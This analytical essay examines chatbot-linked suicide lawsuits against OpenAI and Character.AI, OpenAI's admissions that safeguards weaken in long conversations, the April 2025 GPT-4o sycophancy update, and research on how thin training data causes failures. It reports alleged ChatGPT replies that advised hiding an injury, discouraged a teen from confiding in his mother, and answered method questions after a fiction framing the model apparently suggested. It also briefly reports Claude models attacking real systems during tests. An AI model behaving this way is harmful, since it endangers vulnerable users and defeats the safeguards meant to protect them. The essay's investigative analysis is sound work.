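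| Date | What Adam told ChatGPT | How ChatGPT allegedly replied |
|---|---|---|
| Late autumn 2024 | He felt lonely and had no happiness | It explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more, without suggesting a professional |
| December 2024 | The thought of suicide calmed his anxiety | It told him he was not alone and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining a way out |
| March 10, 2025 | He often thought about suicide and had come close | It called this "active suicidal ideation" and told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to |
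| March 21 | He asked about methods, then asked something more specific | It answered the first question, gave crisis resources at the second, then answered that too when he said he was creating a character |
| March 24 | He had attempted suicide for the second time | It said it was sorry, offered to stay with him and explained how to hide his injury |
| March 27 | He had made a third attempt | It warned that his life could be in danger and suggested medical attention, but hours later called it wise not to open up to his mother for now |
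| April 4 | He sent photographs of injuries | It gave first-aid advice and suggested medical attention, but did not insist when he played the injuries down |
| April 10 and 11 | He did not want his parents to blame themselves | It offered to help him write to them, and later answered practical questions about his preparations |

By the parents' own account, ChatGPT pointed Adam to help many times. When he wrote that he would kill himself that night, it gently suggested reaching out to someone, and then the conversation continued. The parents' main complaint is that after the referrals ChatGPT kept talking, answered the next question, and sometimes steered Adam away from the people who could have helped.

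ChatGPT also seems to have recognized that Adam's messages were about suicide. It used the correct clinical term on March 10, a month before he died. A language model can produce the right term without understanding much, since the term often follows such messages in its training text, but the model had still connected his messages with suicide. In this respect the case resembles the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software detected the pedestrian several seconds before the impact but did not act on the detection in time.

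The March 21 exchange was a different kind of failure. ChatGPT answered a general question about methods, resisted a more specific one, and then complied after one sentence about a fictional character. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had suggested this workaround by offering to help if Adam was asking for a piece of writing. OpenAI accuses Adam of getting around its safeguards, but that accusation is much weaker if ChatGPT had shown him how.

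The parents also say that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot's replies are usually longer than its user's messages, and a reply that gives a suicide hotline number also counts as a mention of suicide.

The counts from OpenAI's moderation software, a separate program that scores messages and images for risk, are better evidence. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Most of these flags were low-confidence, with 181 scoring above 50% and only 23 above 90%. But the rise would have been obvious to anyone who looked at the weekly totals. The complaint also says the software scored Adam's last photograph at 0%, although ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the photograph's purpose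 minutes later.

The Raines describe their son's death as "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and blame deliberate design choices. They list a memory that stored personal details, a human-like manner, constant availability, pressure to keep talking, and heightened sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of their interests. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version to market. Unlike Marcus, the family treats the replies as the product's normal behaviour with a vulnerable user. They have a legal reason to prefer this explanation, because a company is easier to blame for a harm it could have foreseen.

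### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI replied in court on November 25, 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death (Claims Journal, 2025). Adam had also told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* also reports OpenAI's claim that he was taking a medication that could make such thoughts worse. Edelson answered that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

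The two sides largely agree about Adam's earlier history. The complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides disagree about whether seven months of conversation made things worse, and his history cannot settle that. A bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk, and OpenAI's safeguards exist to protect such users.

The number of referrals is also uncertain. The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data supplied by the family's lawyers, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure is more than 100. The two counts may use different definitions. For example, one may include only explicit warnings and the other every suggestion to talk to somebody.

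Neither total shows when the referrals came, just as Tesla's count of 19 warnings to Steven Hendrickson doesn't show when he received them. If a hundred referrals were spread evenly from December to April, that would suggest the safeguards kept working alongside the harmful replies. If most came in the winter and few in the last week, that would suggest the safeguards weakened over time. The full log would show which of these happened.

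### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin, a Texas college student, began using ChatGPT for homework. According to his family's account, summarised by PolitiFact, casual conversations about recipes and coursework became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Shamblin and the chatbot eventually wrote "I love you" to each other. He died by suicide in July 2025, aged 23. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that his parents sued on November 6, alleging that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after the upgrade to GPT-4o.

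The alleged timing would be useful evidence if it is accurate. If the conversations changed when the model changed, the cause is more likely to be something OpenAI did to GPT-4o than a limitation that all language models share. But comparing one person's conversations before and after the change provides only weak evidence, since many other things may have changed in the same months. Replaying Shamblin's earlier messages to both models would be a better test.

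OpenAI's public response has been general. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which mostly concerns the Raine case, the company wrote that it was reviewing the newer filings. Three months later, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it asked people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

### Sewell Setzer

The earliest of the three lawsuits concerns a different company, Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used the service and later died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that the chatbot's content and design were responsible for his death.

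Character.AI moved to dismiss the case with legal arguments that did not depend on the contents of the logs. In the motion, quoted in slides from George Mason University (2026), the company compared the suit to failed suits over music, films and video games, and argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. It also argued that product liability law does not cover a service or intangible ideas, and that Garcia had identified no legal duty the company owed her son.

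Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that she treated Character.AI as a product because the alleged harms came from alleged defects in its design. Google and the founders also stayed in the case, according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented Garcia.

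This ruling decided a motion to dismiss, so the judge assumed that the alleged facts were true and asked only whether the law would then offer a remedy. The court did not find that the chatbot caused the death, though people sometimes cite the ruling as if it had. The ruling matters a great deal for later lawsuits but adds no evidence about the conversations.

Logs from a service like Character.AI are also harder to interpret than ChatGPT's, because a disturbing line may fit a story the software is continuing. Such a line can still harm a 14-year-old, but it is weaker evidence that the software misread the user's situation.

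### What an excerpted log can prove

The quotations in a complaint are probably accurate, because the other side has the same logs and would expose an invented one. Selective quotation is a bigger problem. Adam Raine also talked with ChatGPT about politics, philosophy, girls and family drama, according to a news account in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI objected that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats and filed the transcripts with the court under seal, which kept them from the public. In an update on December 17, 2025, OpenAI wrote that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. OpenAI also selects from the sealed log when it cites "more than 100" referrals.

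Lawyers learned of the conversations in the death cases because someone died, so these cases leave out users who received similar replies and lived, as well as users whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a friend. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations, so some users would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Several deaths among so many users therefore do not show whether ChatGPT raised the risk.

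The complaints are not fully independent of one another. In November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs asked a California court to handle their cases together with the Raines'. Their memorandum, published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lists the same harmful design features as the Raine complaint, in the same words. Lawyers from the Tech Justice Law Project worked on both documents. The similarity may reflect a real pattern in the product, but some of it comes from the lawyers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reasonably calls such a motion "a partisan presentation".

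Whether a chatbot responded badly is a separate question from whether its responses caused a death. A court that awards damages for a death has to answer both, but someone judging the software often needs to answer only the first. If ChatGPT did tell a suicidal 16-year-old that it was wise to keep his pain from his mother, that was a serious failure, whether or not a different answer would have saved him. Proof that a chatbot contributed to a death would not by itself show what was wrong with the software.

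A conversation log, like a video of a crash, shows the behaviour but leaves out most of the processing behind it. An investigator would also need to know which version of the model wrote each reply, what stored information about the user it received with the message, how the moderation software scored each exchange, and whether a high score triggered anything. Without this information, a harmful reply could equally have been caused by the model, the memory feature, or a moderation threshold set too high.

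### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued. The statement does not mention Adam Raine, though it refers to recent "heartbreaking cases". According to the statement, OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and direct users to help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line. It also describes separate classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which check the replies and block those that break the rules.

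OpenAI then admits two weaknesses. The first is that the safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges", and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that breaks its own rules. The second is that the classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is, so replies that should be blocked get through.

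This admission is stronger evidence than most of what the plaintiffs offer, because making it was against OpenAI's interest. It also matches much of the Raine complaint. The March replies came after months of conversation, and the alleged 0% score for the last photograph would be an extreme case of a classifier underestimating severity. However, OpenAI did not say that either weakness contributed to Adam's death. The length of the conversation also doesn't explain March 21 well, because a single sentence about a character reversed a refusal that day.

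The admission concerns how the safeguards behave in common cases. Most exchanges with ChatGPT are short, and a company that tests mainly short ones will find that its safeguards work. A person in a lasting crisis is likely to write for hours and return the next day, so the safeguards may be weakest in the conversations that need them most. A test with one alarming message would miss this.

OpenAI describes what happens in long conversations but doesn't explain why, and its description fits two possible explanations. One is distribution shift. A language model receives the earlier conversation as part of its input each time it writes a reply, so a long conversation is a very different input from a short one, and training may have included few examples like it. The other is that OpenAI may have rewarded the model for agreeable replies, which would make it match the user's mood more closely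 over time.

Part of the problem was how OpenAI chose to handle the risks ChatGPT detected. When ChatGPT detected a user who planned to harm other people, OpenAI could send the conversation to human reviewers, who could contact the police if the threat was imminent. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. That choice is defensible, but it meant that even when ChatGPT correctly detected suicidal intent, the user mainly received more text from the chatbot. Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist quoted in the AI Incident Database's account, said chatbots can be very good at helping young people work through things but are "really stupid" at recognising when to pass someone on to an expert.

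In August 2025, OpenAI promised to make its safeguards keep working in long conversations and to carry information about suicidal intent from one chat to the next. By May 2026 it was testing short summaries that gave the model safety-related context, but it still described recognising risks that become clear only over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after these promises were made. His father alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that in late March Mathias asked it whether he should kill himself, the same question that Nabla's tester had asked GPT-3. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the lawsuit over his death alleges that ChatGPT romanticised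 death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter that looks for dangerous terms would not flag these words, because they are harmless in almost any other conversation.

### The lawsuits as of December 2026

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are now in a single California proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered twelve cases coordinated, including those of the Raine and Shamblin families. (The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen, but the order lists twelve.) OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until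 a trial judge took over.

Counting every case in the proceeding overstates the number of ChatGPT suicide lawsuits. Five of the eight cases in the original request concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. Other cases in the proceeding allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or damaged users' mental health, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

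The number of suits has grown quickly. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen at the time of a July hearing, where plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge the number could reach 50 or more. By December 1 there were 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. The increase may have as much to do with publicity and active law firms as with any change in the chatbot.

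A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, but someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that OpenAI made design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, and that a design can be defective. Judge Conway's ruling on Character.AI helps them, but it came from a federal court in Florida and does not bind a California judge.

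On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share the same outside lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical, so these suits are not eight separate investigations either.

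The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. To show that OpenAI misled the public, the states do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so their case may be easier to win than the families' cases. A victory for the states could therefore leave the cause of those deaths undecided.

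As of early December 2026, the coordinated cases appeared to have no trial date and no ruling on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. Swift reports that the litigation could last for years. It may still produce the records the public lacks, since the plaintiffs' lawyers expect OpenAI and the other parties to exchange terabytes of data before any trial.

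## Deciding whether thin training data caused the failure

A good record shows what a system did, but the same crash or harmful reply can result from any of several causes. Marcus and Koopman point to thin training data. There are at least five other possible causes, and an investigator can check for each.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Human override | A person's input, not the software's plan, produced the dangerous action | Pedal, steering and control data from the seconds before the failure |
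| Degraded sensor input | The system misses ordinary things as well as strange ones when its view is poor | The same scene with clean input gets the right response |
| A category missing from the design | The system fails on a whole class of cases, however common they are | The design has no entry for the class, and more examples change nothing |
| A training goal that rewards pleasing the user | Errors lean toward what the user seems to want, even in common situations | The reply changes when only the user's wishes change, or when only the reward changes |
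| Weakening over a long conversation | The same message gets a good reply early and a bad one late | The good reply returns when the investigator removes the earlier conversation |
| Thin data | Accuracy falls as relevant training examples become scarcer | Adding or removing such examples changes accuracy on similar held-out cases |

Several of these can contribute to one failure, so finding one does not end the search.

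### An order for the checks

Investigators should consider thin training data last. Almost any failure in an unusual situation looks as if thin data caused it, and a proper check needs the training set, which usually only the company has. The other causes leave evidence that is easier to find. Even after ruling them out, an investigator needs positive evidence that the training set had too few relevant examples, because the real cause may be one that nobody has thought of.

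Human override is the quickest explanation to check. In the Katy crash, the driver controlled the speed with the accelerator, so a lack of training examples can't explain the crash unless the car first did something that made the driver react. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a user who presents a request as fiction, as Adam Raine allegedly did. The comparison is poor because a driver who floors the accelerator takes the decision away from the software, while a chatbot still produces the reply. A safeguard is weak if one sentence about a fictional character is enough to switch it off.

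An investigator can next test whether the sensors caused the failure by giving the software a clean version of the scene, or by adding glare to images that it normally handles well. In several of the low-visibility crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD missed a vehicle ahead, even though vehicles are among the most common things in driving footage. Thin data could still have affected the program that checks visibility, which may have learned from too few images of glare and dust.

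The design of the software can show that a category is missing. Marquette University Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020) explains that Uber's software gave pedestrians in a crosswalk the goal of crossing the street, but gave no goal to pedestrians elsewhere in the road. The software could predict the movement of those pedestrians only from their earlier positions, which it discarded whenever it changed their label.

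People who cross away from a crosswalk are hardly an edge case. A one-day count for the NTSB found 66 pedestrians on the stretch of road where Elaine Herzberg died, and the median had four signs against crossing there. More training images of such people might have helped the driving system label them more consistently, but its design would still have kept it from assigning them the goal of crossing the road.

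### Evidence that rarity lowers accuracy

Researchers have tested the effect of rarity most directly in language models, because they can search the training text and count how often a fact appears. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand.

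Models may fail on questions about obscure subjects because those questions are harder, rather than because the training data is thin. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human answers to a second set of questions, and people did best on the questions about the rarest subjects. That comparison is weak, because the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them and articles on obscure subjects tend to be shorter.

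Their retraining experiment is much better evidence. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that started with few, because both models did badly on them. The counts of relevant documents were crude. In a hand check of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

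The questions fell in nearly the same order of frequency in all five public text collections the study compared, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. An investigator who can't see a company's training text can therefore roughly estimate these frequencies from public text. This doesn't help with Tesla, whose training images are not public.

Rarity in training data also affects skills. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on simple ciphers that move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Moving by 12 places is no harder than moving by 13, but the 13-place cipher is over 100 times more common in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but decoded the same sentence from the 12-place cipher as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also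 multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong with 7/5 and 31.

McCoy and colleagues found another effect that people can easily mistake for a lack of training data. On a single cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The model had the same training on the task in both conditions, but it tended to replace an improbable answer with a more fluent one. A chatbot might fail in the same way after a long, bleak conversation if another bleak line is the most likely continuation, even if its training included many good replies to people in distress. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes, so these figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use.

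Models that reason before answering have closed much of the gap between common and rare tasks. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters. But it produced far more text before answering for second letters, the rarer task. It also did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order when sorting was made harder by starting every word in the list with "i". Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. A near-perfect score on easy cases can therefore hide an effect of rarity, so an investigator should also test harder ones.

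### Missing knowledge and knowledge out of reach

Newer work suggests that rare facts are not always missing from a model. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the fact appeared and had it continue the text. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions.

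| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the least-read fifth of pages | Facts from the most-read fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain from reasoning first | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

Most of the difference was in recall. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated that models might need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia. However, page views only approximate how often a fact appears in training text, and Wikipedia leaves out many very obscure facts.

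An investigator can easily test whether the model lacked the knowledge by asking the failed question again with helpful context, or by letting the model reason before it answers. If it then answers correctly, it probably had the knowledge but failed to retrieve it, so collecting more data may be the wrong fix.

Another test is to supply the missing information. If thin training data caused the failure, this should help a lot on rare cases and little or not at all on common ones. *Think Before You Link* (2026) studied matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database. A model that reasoned and looked things up beat an earlier system by 6.9 points overall and by as much as 23.3 points on groups of rare names. But for a model that didn't reason first, keyword search lowered overall accuracy by 4.9 points, because irrelevant results interfered with answers it already had.

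### How many examples are too few

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why no fixed number of examples is enough. In a simplified network that they could analyse exactly, many tasks compete for limited space. Each task needs certain features, which are patterns the network must represent to get the answer right. Each feature has a utility:

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces the error on that task

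A network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is how much a feature reduces the error on a task multiplied by the task's share of the training examples. Suppose a minor detail of a common task reduces the error by 0.01 and the task makes up half of all examples, giving a utility of 0.005. Suppose the main feature of a rare task reduces the error by 1, but the task makes up only 0.25% of examples, giving a utility of 0.0025. A small network then learns the minor detail and leaves out the rare task altogether. Utility doesn't include how much a mistake matters to people, so a fatal error counts no more than a trivial one unless engineers give it extra weight.

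Huang and colleagues then trained real language models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. They varied how often each task appeared, from about a thousand examples per training batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models did much better on the rarer tasks, including on held-out examples. In the smaller models, updates from ordinary text interfered with what the model had learned from one rare example before the next appeared. Longer gaps between examples also made learning worse, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

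Data can therefore be thin for one model and sufficient for a larger one. If a larger model trained on the same data improves mainly on the rare cases, that is evidence that thin data caused the failures. The experiment used small models and artificial tasks, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any threshold in a commercial chatbot or a car.

A model with thin data may also learn a shortcut that usually works. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in a model's training text, and found that a few appeared very often and most appeared far less. Larger countries tended to get more mentions, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so a model can often pick the larger of two countries by picking the one mentioned more often. One can test for this shortcut by asking the model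 to compare a small country that is mentioned often with a large one that is mentioned rarely. Errors that consistently favour the country with more mentions are better evidence of the shortcut than a low average score.

Retraining is also an imperfect test, because thin data may still be the cause when adding a few examples doesn't fix the failure. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained existing models further on updated facts and found that the frequency of a name was the strongest predictor of whether they learned or kept the new facts. The models barely learned facts about rare names, and never learned some of them.

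### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

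The cause was how OpenAI rewarded the model. After a model has learned from text, OpenAI has it write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and according to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

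Thin training data is a poor explanation for this episode. The change affected ordinary conversations in a product with 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI removed it by restoring the earlier version. The rollback shows that something in the update was responsible, but not which part. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and it called its explanation an "early assessment". The new reward is still the best explanation because it gives a reason to expect more flattery, and fresher data alone does not.

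OpenAI's checks missed the problem because it had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and its trial with a small group of users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks it had rewarded in training. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because its quantitative results looked good.

This update can't explain the replies to Adam Raine, who died two weeks before its release. But it shows that a reward can produce the kind of behaviour his parents describe. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. To test whether an earlier reward had already caused the problem, OpenAI would have to replay his messages to versions of the model trained with different rewards.

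Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, and that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. The situation was unusual and Anthropic had never tested one like it, but the company attributed the failure to biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking in reruns that made the real-world danger clearer.

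### What a long conversation changes

The simplest check for weakening is to resend the last message without the earlier conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) made a similar comparison on 15 models, giving them tasks either in one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six tasks when the instructions came in pieces. The models' best attempts got somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much more. The models often guessed too early what the user wanted and then stuck to the guess.

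The models could do the same tasks from a single message, so a lack of knowledge about the tasks can't explain most of the drop. Conversation length may not explain it either, because the user's instructions were also incomplete until the last turn. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model assumes. They report that a method designed to reduce this mismatch made the drop significantly smaller.

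*MARS-Bench* (2025) presented identical records of sports matches either as a 20-turn dialogue or as one long message. Most models did worse with the dialogue, although the strongest, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not. Splitting the same content into turns can therefore lower performance, but more capable models may not be affected. These experiments make OpenAI's account of weakening safeguards more plausible, but they used tasks with clear right answers and no distressed users, so they don't show that the account applies to any particular death.

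### Whether conversations about suicide are rare

People have written a huge amount about suicide, in novels, news reports, medical guidelines and online forums, which is a serious objection to blaming thin training data for ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine. ChatGPT also used the correct clinical term and repeatedly referred him to help, so it had relevant knowledge and could use it.

The relevant training examples for a chatbot are those that combine the user's situation with a good reply, rather than all text about the subject. Kandpal and colleagues similarly had to count documents that contained both a question's subject and its answer, because counting documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy for the rarest pairs. Adam's situation was months of friendly conversation about schoolwork and family, with scattered signs of danger and later questions that might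 look harmless on their own. Good replies to that situation are probably scarce in public text, partly because crisis counsellors keep their conversations private.

OpenAI's later work supports this narrower version of the thin-data explanation. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes new guidance to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says such signs can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". After OpenAI updated its policies and trained the model to recognise signs that build up gradually, safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

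One would expect that improvement if the model had lacked relevant examples. But the training could also have worked by reducing an excessive tendency to agree, because training on good replies changes which replies the model is likely to give.

The explanation can also become impossible to refute, because any situation is rare if described in enough detail. Nobody had ever had exactly Adam's conversation before, for example. An investigator should therefore say in advance which features are supposed to be rare, then change them one at a time. One test could put all the indirect signs into a single message, and another could keep the long conversation but end it with an explicit statement of intent. If the model also fails when the message is short and explicit, a shortage of long, indirect examples is not the main cause.

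An investigator can distinguish thin training data from sycophancy by varying what the user wants in two long conversations with the same signs of danger. In the first, the user wants approval for hiding their pain from family. In the second, the user wants to be persuaded to tell their family about it. A model trained on too few long conversations should do badly in both, while one that has mainly learned to please users should do much worse in the first.

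Adam asked about methods directly, so indirect signs don't explain the March 21 exchange any better than length does. ChatGPT could have dropped its refusal because of sycophancy or because a safety rule had too broad an exception for fiction.

### The procedure applied to five cases

| Case | Best-supported cause | What counts against other causes | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fontana, 2021 | None yet; Koopman suggests thin data | Tesla says the car began to brake, which counts against a complete failure to react | Whether the software lacked examples of overturned trucks, had poor or conflicting camera data, or detected the truck and braked too late |
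| Tesla's low-visibility crashes | Degraded camera input, which the software failed to detect in time | In several crashes FSD missed an ordinary vehicle, so an unfamiliar obstacle is a poor explanation | Whether the visibility software had too few examples of glare, fog and dust |
| Tempe, 2018 | A category missing from the design, made worse by discarded positions and delayed braking | Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the operator began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it | Whether more examples of people pushing bicycles would have steadied the labels |
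| Katy, 2026 | Human override | The driver pressed the accelerator to 100%, so thin data can't explain the speed | Why the driver pressed it, and whether FSD would have made the turn |
| Adam Raine, 2025 | Sycophancy and weakening over a long conversation are both plausible | ChatGPT recognised suicidal thoughts and gave referrals, so it did not lack basic knowledge; the April 25 update came too late | How much each contributed, and whether training included enough long conversations with indirect signs |

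## Testing whether a model understands the situation it is in

To test whether a system has a usable model of the situations it meets, researchers have to use cases where different internal rules would give different answers, or look inside the system to see which rule it uses. Finding the cause of one failure does not show whether the system has such a model, and neither do good results on ordinary cases, because many different rules give the same answers on ordinary cases and different answers on rare ones.

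### Two rules that agree 99% of the time

Suppose one car brakes for anything solid in its lane, and another brakes only for things that look like vehicles, people or bicycles. If 990 of every 1,000 obstacles are vehicles, people or bicycles, both cars brake correctly for those 990, but the second car hits the other ten. A test with 100 randomly chosen obstacles has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none of the unusual ones, in which case both cars get a perfect score.

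A program can score well on a test while ignoring the situation completely. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A high rate of legal moves therefore doesn't show that a program understands the board.

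Training has the same difficulty as the tester. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different systems that do equally well on a held-out test. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate that depends on two unknowns:

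growth rate = transmission rate − 1 / (days a person stays infectious)

An epidemic with a transmission rate of 0.3 and ten infectious days grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with a transmission rate of 0.7 and two infectious days. Both fit the early case counts equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and only about 5% at the peak of the second. Even a forecaster who predicts the early weeks accurately therefore cannot tell from them which epidemic is coming.

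D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in large networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. On the standard test, all 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The standard scores did not reliably predict which classifiers would do best on the pixelated images.

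Anyone who can retrain the system can therefore investigate why it fails in a rare case by training several copies. If every copy fails in that case, the training data probably favour the wrong rule or contain too little about the right one. If some copies succeed, the data allowed the right rule but the training procedure did not favour it.

A model can be very accurate while using the wrong rule. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a medical example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). A neural network was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, as doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did.

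### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made a more general argument of this kind. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side replies sensibly. The list would be enormous but finite. When a user types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its next line. After the user's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

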